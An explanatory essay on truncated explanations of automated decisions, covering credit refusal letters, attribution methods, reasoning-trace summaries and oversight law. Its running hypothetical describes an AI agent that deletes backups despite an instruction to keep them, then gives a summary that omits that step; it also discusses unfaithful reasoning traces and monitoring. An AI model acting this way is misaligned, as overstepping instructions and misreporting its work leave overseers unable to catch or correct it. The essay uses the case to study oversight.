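# Truncated explanations and how much of a decision an overseer must see

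## What a shortened explanation can leave out

A truncated explanation is an account of an AI system's decision that omits part of a fuller existing account. Most explanations of automated decisions are truncated: readers get a list of the few largest factors, a passage with some words highlighted, or a summary of the text a model wrote while working out its answer. Designers shorten explanations because the full account may run to thousands of numbers or tens of thousands of words, which hardly anyone has time to read. Whether the short version is enough depends on what it omits and what its reader has to decide.

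A bank might score loan applications with a statistical model that weighs forty facts about each applicant. One applicant scores below the pass mark, and the bank sends her a letter giving three reasons: length of residence, recent late payments, and debt relative to income. This letter would be ordinary in the United States. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule for credit refusals, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The commentary describes more than four reasons as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so the letter can list "length of residence" without telling the applicant that she moved too recently.

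The applicant still does not know how much each of the three reasons counted, whether correcting all three would get her the loan, or how the other thirty-seven facts affected the decision. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, mentions the case where a user is given the most significant factors but the one she cares about is not among them. The applicant would be in this position if she suspected that her postcode had counted against her. A credit officer who hears her appeal with only the letter knows no more about the decision than she does.

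Suppose a company has told an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and operating software, to keep a server running. Overnight, the agent deletes a folder of old backups. In a four-line summary for the administrator, it reports that the disk was nearly full, that it looked for large files, that the oldest backups took up the most space, and that it deleted them. The administrator cannot tell from this whether the agent looked for other copies first or came across anything that should have stopped it.

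A much longer record may well exist. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that covers GPT-5.5, says a model can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before responding. OpenAI bills developers for this text but does not show it to them, though they can ask for a summary.

The credit officer and the administrator are both overseers. An overseer is a person or monitoring model that must accept, reject, correct or investigate an AI system's decision. An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. People often accept partial explanations. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper on the formal theory of causation, takes an example from Gärdenfors in which someone wonders why Victoria is tanned. "Victoria took a vacation in the Canary Islands" satisfies most people, although it fails in the unlikely case that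 she saw no sun there. A truncated explanation is different because someone had the missing information and removed it, and the reader may not know this.

### Attributions, highlights and reasoning traces

A feature is one item of a model's input, such as an applicant's income or a single pixel of an image. A feature attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output, relative to a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from how people assign blame, by imagining the supposed cause absent and asking what would have been different. The input that represents this absence is called the baseline. For an image model, it is often an all-black image.

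When an input has forty features, or several thousand pixels, the reader usually gets a top-k list, which shows only the k features with the largest attributions. The bank's letter is like a top-k list of three without the numbers. Which three reasons it gives depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of everyone who applied. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

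Highlighting applies the same idea to text. The features are tokens, and instead of a table the reader sees the original passage with the most influential words shaded. Suppose a filter blocks an email and shades "urgent", "invoice" and "today". The reader can take this in quickly, but it loses more than a list of numbers does. Shading shows, at best, roughly how much each word mattered. It does not show that two words mattered only because they appeared together. If the filter also counted the lack of a greeting against the email, shading cannot show that, because there is no word to shade.

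Many current models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these models as ones that "show their working". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computation in a single step, so it works through a hard problem in parts, writing down each intermediate result and using it as input for the next part. The trace looks like ordinary prose, with frequent use of "therefore". A reasoning summary is a shorter text, usually written by a second model, that the overseer gets instead of the trace. The administrator's four lines are a reasoning summary.

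### Two losses

Even the fullest available explanation of a model's decision leaves out some of the computation behind it. Showing the overseer only part of that explanation leaves out more.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to argue that a reasoning trace can omit much of a model's work before anyone shortens it, even though the model wrote it while working. A person stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and her memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She writes what she needs for the next interval, which may be only the result of some mental arithmetic, and she forgets the arithmetic at the reset. A photograph of the finished board would show every word but miss much of her work. On this view, a trace is a set of notes for continuing a computation, and such notes can leave out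 nearly all of how the writer arrived at them.

When a model writes its answer, it can use the original prompt as well as its reasoning trace, so something in the prompt can also shape the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. The trace may then read well, and even agree with the answer, without having produced it.

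How large the first loss is depends partly on how developers build models. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model means that such models reveal less of their "thinking". OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

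Even before it is shortened, an attribution that gives each feature a single number cannot show how the features combined, and it cannot include anything that is not a feature. *Causes and Explanations* gives an example of the second problem. Suppose Victoria could also have got her tan from a tanning salon, but the salon is one of the background factors that an explanation may not mention. Her tan then has no complete explanation, no matter how many permitted facts are listed.

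A small example from Levy and colleagues shows how the two losses differ. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems, and after each round it writes down the number it has found: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. If the user's printout shows only the last two, the user is missing part of the record, which is the second loss. Printing all six numbers repairs that loss but leaves the first unchanged, because the record still doesn't show how the program got from one number to the next, and more than one procedure could have produced the same six. Having the program log every multiplication and addition would repair the first loss, but a user who still received only 14 and 42 would gain nothing from the log.

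A company can immediately close the gap between a full trace and its summary by releasing the trace. Narrowing the gap between the trace and the decision itself requires a better method of explanation or a differently built model. That gap is also much harder to measure. Anyone with access to a trace and its summary can compare the two, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that there is generally no true explanation to check an explanation against, and that anyone who had one wouldn't need the method being tested. Comparing a summary with its trace therefore doesn't show how much of the decision the trace captured.

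### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can contain no errors and still mislead. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from formal logic to distinguish soundness, which is how far what an explanation says is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), from completeness, which is how much of what drove the decision it includes ("the whole truth"). The paper treats them separately because a designer can reduce one without changing the other, as the researchers did in an experiment with a music recommender. Describing a system as a set of simple rules when it really adds up weights makes the explanation less sound, while showing only some of the similar users on whom a recommendation is based makes it less complete.

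In the example of the deleted backups, suppose the trace contains one more step than the summary. The agent opened a text file in the folder, read an instruction to keep the backups until an audit in March, decided the instruction was probably out of date, and went ahead. Every line of the summary is still true. The disk was nearly full, the backups were the largest files, and the agent deleted them to make room. An administrator who might have let the deletion pass after reading those four lines would, on reading the fifth, stop the agent and start restoring files. Checking each line of the summary against the trace would not catch this kind of fault, because the missing step doesn't make any of those lines false.

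A complete record can also mislead. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds ten to each Catalan number before writing it down and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. Its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who takes these entries at face value is wrong about all six.

Researchers often treat the two faults as one failure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace may omit an influence and so be incomplete without being false. A network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so a step-by-step account of it has to leave things out. This is a fair point about what faithfulness should mean, and it matters to anyone trying to repair a trace. It doesn't help the administrator, though, because the omission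 caused all the harm in that case.

Under the credit rule, the CFPB requires a lender's explanation to be sound, meaning that every stated reason is accurate, but only partly complete. The lender must include every principal reason but may leave out lesser ones.

### Three meanings of "complete"

Writers in this literature use "complete" for at least three properties, so a supplier can truthfully call an explanation complete in one sense while the buyer understands the word in another.

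The first property is that the attributions of all the features sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still uses the word this way. A plainer name is the adding-up property. It is useful when the size of the output matters, as when a model sets insurance premiums from people's credit records. But it is weak evidence about how the model works, because the attributions can have the right total even when individual ones are wrong. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which splits a language model's output exactly into parts, describes the split as "an accounting identity" that does not test faithfulness.

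In the second sense, an explanation is complete if the part shown is enough to determine the output. This is usually called sufficiency. *Why Not?* (2026) covers software that plans missions under constraints. When a user asks why the plan excludes something, a complete explanation in this paper cites constraints that together prove the plan could not include it.

The third meaning is that the account names every factor that mattered. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models look for circuits, sets of components inside a network that carry out some behaviour between them. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a circuit counts as complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for the behaviour. This comes closest to "the whole truth", and it is the sense that the word should keep. (Sokol and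 Flach have yet another use for it, namely how well an explanation of one case carries over to similar cases.)

An explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another. If the bank sent the applicant an alphabetical list of all forty facts in its model, she would see every factor but could not add anything up or work out the decision.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that takes two inputs and outputs the smaller. The baseline is zero for both inputs and their actual values are 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, credits the whole change to the first input. An older method, from the economics of sharing costs, credits half to each. Under both methods, the credits add up to the full change in output. Yet the output would fall to zero if the second input did, so integrated gradients gives no credit to an input the output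 depended on. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Sufficiency fails to guarantee the third property in a different way. Zaman and Srivastava note that a reasoning trace can be detailed enough for an outside observer to reach the same answer, yet never mention a cue in the prompt. An overseer who checks only whether they could have predicted the answer from what they were shown would pass the trace whether or not it mentioned the cue.

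A shortened explanation can also leave out a second reason that would have produced the same decision alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a hypothetical model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A description of one circuit reproduces the output perfectly but leaves out half of what the model used. Similarly, suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and would have refused this applicant for her credit score anyway. The lender's letter mentions only the bankruptcy, which is true and enough to explain the refusal. She reapplies once the bankruptcy is off her record, and the lender refuses her because of her score.

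## Deciding how much the overseer needs to see

Designing or assessing an explanation like the bank's letter starts with identifying the judgement the overseer must make and asking which omissions could change it. Two readers of the same output can need different things. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, gives the example of a predicted house price. The seller may want to know how to raise it, while a realtor may want to know why it differs from her own estimate. The seller can ignore anything she has no power to change, such as the street, but the realtor needs to know about the street because it may be the reason her estimate differs from the model's.

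### Five judgements

The credit officer hearing an appeal has to accept or override one decision. She needs to know how far the applicant's score fell below the pass mark, which factors pulled it down or up, and what values the bank had on file for them. Suppose the applicant missed by two points, and the fourth-largest factor was a debt that cost her five points and that she had in fact repaid. A list of three would hide the one fact that reverses the refusal. If she missed by forty points and all the unlisted factors together cost her six, the officer can do without them, as long as someone tells her the forty and the six. (This works for a model that simply adds up points. Where factors interact, six points may not be the most that the unlisted ones could restore.)

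An adviser helping the applicant contest the refusal needs the facts the bank held about her, because a factual error is the easiest thing to dispute. The adviser also needs to know what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the application. The dangerous omission is again a second ground for refusal, which the lender may not have looked at yet. Some lenders score an application first and pass it to a member of staff only if the score is high enough. Under the CFPB commentary on US credit rules, the stated reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who fixes every problem listed in a letter about her score may therefore still fail the second stage.

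An auditor looking for unlawful bias needs different evidence. A top-k list shows only the largest factors, but the auditor needs to check particular factors whatever their rank. Postcode might rank twelfth for every applicant, and so appear in no letter, yet still tip hundreds of borderline cases against one ethnic group. If the law also forbids disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking policy that falls harder on one group without good enough justification, even a full list for each applicant would not be enough. The auditor would have to compare results across groups.

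Whether US law forbids disparate impact in lending now depends on who is suing and where. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, has expressly excluded disparate impact since 21 July 2026. Another firm's note, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), advises lenders not to stop testing for it immediately, because private plaintiffs may still try to bring such claims under the statute. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* adds that numerous state laws still recognize disparate impact, and gives New Jersey as an example. In the EU, a company that wants to compare groups may lack data on who belongs to which. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets companies process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary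 to detect and correct bias, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it does not require them to look for bias.

A manager deciding whether to use the model on next year's applicants has to predict how it will treat new cases, and more detail about one old case helps her little. A list of factors may show that two years at the same address took twelve points off an applicant's score, but not how many points three years would have taken off. Researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The manager needs a global explanation, or at least a spread of cases that shows how the effect of each factor changes with its value and with the other factors. Ten short explanations of well-chosen cases may help her more than one exhaustive explanation.

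Of the five, detecting misconduct by an agent is the hardest to do from a short account. In the case of the deleted backups, the decisive step was a single line about an instruction to keep the files, which might have been among thousands of lines about disk space. The administrator did not know to ask for it, and no ranking by size or frequency would have brought it to the top. If the agent writes its own summary, whatever led it to disregard the instruction may also lead it to leave the instruction out. An overseer looking for misconduct therefore needs access to the whole record, including the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the instructions it came across. A person can seldom read all of that, but a monitoring model can, and it can pass the suspicious parts to a person.

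### The case for short accounts

Most causes of a decision interest no one. The causes of the bank's decision to refuse the applicant include that she applied, that the bank was open and that its computers were running. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They are good at picking one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number.

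Miller also found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her but approved her colleague. If the two have the same income and debts and differ only in their payment record, "recent late payments" is the whole answer to her question. Adding thirty-nine facts that the two share, or that did not matter, would answer something she did not ask. On this view, a short explanation can fully answer a narrow question. The selection methods in the CFPB commentary similarly choose reasons by comparing the applicant with other people.

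Some technical methods also produce brief explanations. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that simulate removing features from a model and measure the effect. The paper connects this approach, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, to the everyday habit of imagining a cause absent. Some of the methods score every feature, while others, such as L2X, select a small set of features that preserves the prediction well. The full set of scores is more complete but harder to read, so a designer who wants both completeness and simplicity has to give up some of each.

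A credit officer who asks the designer to hide every contribution smaller than a tenth of a point is being sensible. If thirty of the forty factors are that small, together they moved the score by less than three points, and they could hardly have mattered for an applicant who missed the cutoff by forty. The officer's limited time strengthens the case for hiding them. If each full list takes ten minutes to read, sixty appeals a day would take ten hours. An officer who insisted on reading every full list would have to skim some of them or leave some appeals unheard, which would harm the applicants in those cases.

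### When selection goes wrong

All of this assumes that whoever shortens the explanation knows what the reader is checking for. This matters because Miller found that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes, and that cognitive biases influence which causes they select. In conversation, the listener can correct a mistaken explainer. An applicant who says "But I was asking about my postcode" can get an answer from a person across the desk, but not from a printed list of three reasons.

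Software that ranks factors by size is built on the assumption that the reader cares most about whatever moved the output most. That assumption suits the applicant who wants to know her main problem, but it is wrong for the auditor and may be wrong for the realtor, who could disagree with the model's output because of a factor the model hardly used. The model's developers are not well placed to correct the assumption either. Miller argues that the people who understand a model best are the wrong people to judge what lay users will find useful, a situation he calls "the inmates running the asylum".

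Even a selector who knows what the reader wants may leave it out if he would rather she didn't find it. A lender facing a discrimination complaint, for example, can easily guess what the complainant's lawyer hopes to see. The commentary permits more than one way of choosing the principal reasons, so the lender has some room to choose the method whose results look best.

Short accounts are easiest to justify when the judgement is narrow, whoever selects the material knows what is being judged, and the reader can ask for more. An appeal against one refusal can meet those conditions, but a search for misconduct does not, because even the overseer can't say in advance which line of the record she needs.

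### Pricing the extra reading

Where the judgement is a verdict on individual cases, a designer can put numbers on the question. Decision theorists value information by how far it improves the choices people make with it. Reading a fuller account is worth something to the overseer if it might change her verdict, and it costs her time. Let *p* be the verdict-change rate, the share of cases in which seeing the full account changes the overseer's verdict. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong verdict and *c* the cost of the extra reading per case. The overseer should see more when

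*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose the full account takes 10 pounds' worth of extra reading time and a wrong verdict costs 2,000 pounds. The threshold is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. If the full account would change more than one verdict in 200, it is worth reading. Over 1,000 cases the sums look like this:

| Verdict-change rate | Verdicts changed | Loss avoided | Cost of reading |
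|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 2% | 20 | £40,000 | £10,000 |

The threshold is low because mistakes usually cost far more than reading does. At these prices, a bank would lose 10 pounds a case by relying on the short account, even if reading the full one changed its officers' minds in only one case in a hundred. To estimate how often officers would change their minds, the bank can have them judge a sample of cases from the short account and then from the full one.

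The calculation assumes that every changed verdict goes from wrong to right. Some will go from right to wrong, because a fuller account can confuse people. If a share *q* of the changes are corrections and the rest are new mistakes, the benefit per case falls to *p* × (2*q* − 1) × *L*. With four corrections for every new mistake, *q* is 0.8, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 0.83%. If *q* is 0.5, the benefit is zero no matter how often verdicts change.

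Reading the full account can also be worth the cost for some applicants even when it isn't on average. Suppose the verdict-change rate is 0.3% overall, which is below the threshold, but 2.1% for the tenth of applicants who scored close to the pass mark and 0.1% for everyone else. Reading the full account costs 10 pounds per applicant and avoids an expected loss of 42 pounds for a borderline applicant but only 2 pounds for any other. The bank should therefore show its officers the full account only in borderline cases. Similarly, the fourth and fifth reasons in an explanation may be worth reading when the other thirty-five are not.

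The rule leaves out several things that matter, starting with who bears the costs. The bank pays for the reading time, but much of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. If the bank bears only 200 of the 2,000 pounds and counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold at 5%, which is ten times too high.

The calculation has no place for rights. If a bank were nearly certain that no explanation would change its refusals, then under the rule it should spend nothing on explaining them. But the applicants would still have a claim to know why they were refused, and any legal right to reasons would still hold.

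Rare catastrophes need a different approach because a trial will probably miss them. Suppose that once in 100,000 tasks an agent does something that costs 50 million pounds, and that anyone reading the full log would have stopped it. The expected loss is 500 pounds a task, so reading every log at 10 pounds each is worthwhile. But a trial in which overseers reread 1,000 logs has only about a 1% chance of including such a task, so an organisation that applies the rule to the trial's results may conclude that it can stop reading. For errors this rare, it has to reason from how bad the outcome could be and how the agent might cause it.

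The rule also does not detect omissions from the fuller account. If neither the summary nor the reasoning trace mentions the real cause of a decision, showing the trace changes no verdicts, so a low verdict-change rate can mean that both accounts are poor.

### What the law asks for

Legislators and courts have mostly based their standards on purpose and set few numbers. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state their principal reasons specifically, according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. Telling an applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, and the CFPB commentary's remark about four reasons is not a limit, so a lender with five principal reasons should give all five.

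The commentary requires a lender's reasons to explain the refusal itself. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that hurt an applicant's credit score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. Listing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain only the score. Lenders must also give the actual reason for a refusal even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

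On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03, which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It also withdrew a circular on lenders' use of the sample refusal forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The regulation and its commentary remain, and none of the three changes that Cooley lists in the 2026 rule concerns the statement of reasons. The duty to give accurate, specific reasons never depended on the circulars, but lenders with complex models now have less official guidance on how to meet it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation.

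European law comes closer to defining the purpose of an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and so could not explain the refusal.

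The Austrian court's expert thought the woman being scored needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value. To check all this, the expert thought, she also needed a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have predicted how the agency would score almost anyone.

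The Court of Justice asked for something shorter. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also said that if the Austrian court confirmed that the result sent to her differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain why.

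The agency had claimed that the details were a trade secret. The Court ruled that in such cases the company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This partly answers the worry about self-interested selection, because the company no longer makes the final decision about what to leave out. The ruling still stands, but the text it interprets may change. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

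The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. In the current text published by the European Commission, *Article 86* lets a person significantly affected by such a decision ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Like "principal reasons", "main elements" allows a truncated account but doesn't specify what can be left out.

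ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the timetable as amended in July 2026. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to the uses in the annex until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can do much with the right it grants before then.

The same delay affects Article 14, on human oversight, which applies to AI built into regulated products only from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. It must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't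 prescribe a list of factors, a reasoning trace or any other kind of explanation, so providers have to work out for each system what overseers must see to do these things.

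## Measuring what a list of top features accounts for

A bank that sends applicants its main reasons for a refusal can work out how much of the decision those reasons cover. Take a smaller version of the bank's model, with twelve features. The average applicant scores +1.3, and the bank approves anyone who scores above 0. For one applicant, an attribution method gives these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution |
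|---|---|
| Length of residence | −0.9 |
| Recent late payments | −0.7 |
| Debt relative to income | −0.5 |
| Savings | +0.6 |
| Years in current job | +0.4 |
| Seven other features | −0.1 each |

The contributions total −1.8. That takes her from +1.3 to −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan. Her letter lists the first three contributions.

The bank could calculate how much those three reasons account for in two ways. If it ignores plus and minus signs, the twelve contributions total 3.8, and the three reasons supply 2.1 of that, or 55%. If it uses the net fall in her score, which was 1.8, the same three reasons account for 117%. The second figure exceeds 100% because her savings and job raised the score by more than the seven small features lowered it. Both percentages are correct, but you can't tell from either that those seven features, all unlisted, together decided the case. Without their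 combined −0.7, she would have scored +0.2 and got the loan.

A longer list doesn't necessarily help. The five largest contributions make up 82% of the absolute total, but a reader who adds them to +1.3 gets +0.2 and would think the bank had approved her.

These sums work because the full list of contributions has the adding-up property, which is lost when someone shortens the list. Starting from +1.3, the three reasons alone give −0.8, which is not her score, and a reader who has only the letter can't tell how far off it is.

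The bank could make the list add up with one extra line, "all other features: +0.3", but that would suggest that everything else had helped her. Two lines would be better, with +1.0 for the hidden features that helped and −0.7 for those that hurt.

### How attribution methods produce the numbers

Shapley values come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the change in the score is what they divide. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. If features interact, the size of a step depends on which features came earlier, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the steps. For feature *i*, the result is

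φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *v*(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. In any one order, the steps add up to the total change in the score, so their averages do too.

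Averaging a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added can push an important feature off a short list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise her risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the first two features is added second gets the whole 4, and each is second in half of the orders, so each averages 2. A letter with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. If the bank had the wrong figure for her credit use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

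Most models cannot run with features missing. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, fills the gaps with values from a sample of other cases, known as background data, and averages the model's outputs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write this as

v(S) = average over background cases Z of f(x's values for S, Z's values for the rest)

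The resulting mixtures may not describe any real person. For this reason, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as a single block. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three produces a record that no applicant could have. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar point about physical systems, where filling in features independently typically creates states the system would never reach.

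Exact calculation also takes a lot of computing. For a model with d features, it needs 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, which is 2,048 for the twelve-feature model and about 550 billion for one with forty features. SHAP software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

Integrated gradients avoids all those combinations by following a single path. The user picks a baseline input *b*, and the method draws a straight line from it to the actual input *x*. At points along the line it measures how steeply the output rises with feature *i*. It then averages these slopes and multiplies by how far the feature moved:

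IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Summing this over all features gives the total change in output along the line, so integrated gradients also has the adding-up property. The formula also explains why the second input gets no credit in the earlier example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the first input is always the smaller, so the slope for the second is zero throughout. The method requires a model whose output changes smoothly, so it suits neural networks but not the decision-tree models common in lending, whose outputs jump.

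LIME builds a simple model that imitates the real one near a single applicant. It makes many altered copies of her record, runs the real model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble her. The imitation *g* is the one that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with w(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²)

where *z* is an altered copy and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The explanation consists of the coefficients of *g*. These are slopes of an imitation, and nothing makes them add up to the score minus a baseline, so LIME lacks the adding-up property. The penalty may also set most of the coefficients to zero, in which case a LIME list is short before anyone trims it.

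### Small features that belong together

Suppose the seven small features in the loan example are the local default rate, the typical house price, the distance to the nearest branch and four others that depend on where the applicant lives. Together they form a neighbourhood factor worth −0.7, as large as late payments, but each is too small to make the list. The applicant would have got the loan if she had lived in an average area. She would be right to suspect that her postcode counted against her, but she couldn't learn this from the letter or from a list of the five largest features. An auditor checking those lists for bias would miss it too.

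Grouping related features before ranking them would have prevented this. Neighbourhood would have tied for second place and replaced debt relative to income in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind, from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, that first combines related features into factors. In a model that adds up points, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions. Where features interact, it is safer to recalculate the Shapley values with the group as a single player.

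One large feature can also conceal others. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. One of its inputs was a loan grade that already reflected the applicant's past defaults. The model relied on the grade, so the separate record of past defaults ranked sixteenth out of seventeen features. They write that a refusal letter that left out defaults might be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

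### Whether the shown features settle the decision

A sufficiency test holds the shown features at the applicant's values and changes the rest, in the simplest version just once. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the usual formula, which is the model's confidence in its original answer minus its confidence given only the top k features, so a lower result is better. The three reasons in the letter do very well on this kind of test. With the other nine features at their average effect, the model's score is −0.8, an even clearer refusal than the real one.

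A single substitution doesn't show whether other values would change the refusal. A more informative measure is the sufficiency rate, the share of cases in which the decision stays the same when the hidden features are varied many times. Of the eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare, the closest to this one also perturbs the features outside the top set, but it measures how much the prediction changes.

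Suppose each feature in the loan model has two equally common values, one that raises the score and one that lowers it by the same amount. Length of residence, for example, changes the score by either +0.9 or −0.9. The table shows how often the bank refuses the loan when some features stay at the applicant's values and the rest vary. In the middle column, they vary independently. In the last column, the seven neighbourhood features always change together, since a person lives in only one place.

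| Features held fixed | Refused, others independent | Refused, the seven move together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 22% |
| Five largest | 23% | 50% |
| Three main adverse reasons | 80% | 75% |
| Three adverse reasons and one of the seven | 84% | 100% |
| Three adverse reasons and four of the seven | 97% | 100% |
| Three adverse reasons and five of the seven | 100% | 100% |

The five largest features cover 82% of the absolute contribution, yet when the others vary independently, those five lead to refusal only 23% of the time, barely more than the 20% for an applicant the bank knows nothing about. The three reasons in the letter lead to refusal 80% of the time because they leave out the two large features in her favour, her savings and her job. A designer who chose lists only by their sufficiency rate would end up omitting such opposing evidence, which a credit officer needs to see when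 hearing an appeal.

Another version of the test uses real cases instead of altered ones. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a measure from Dasgupta and colleagues that counts how many other inputs with the same explanation received the same prediction. A bank using it would have to include approved applicants with the same three largest adverse factors as a refused applicant. If it included only people who had received refusal letters, the score would always be 100% and therefore meaningless.

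### Guaranteed reasons and nearly guaranteed ones

A formal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts scoring each feature with looking for a set of features that preserves the output.

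If the loan features vary independently, the shortest guaranteed reason for the refusal contains eight of the twelve features. It consists of the three main adverse reasons and any five of the seven small ones. There are 21 ways to choose those five, so 21 guaranteed reasons are equally short, and nothing in the model makes one preferable to the others.

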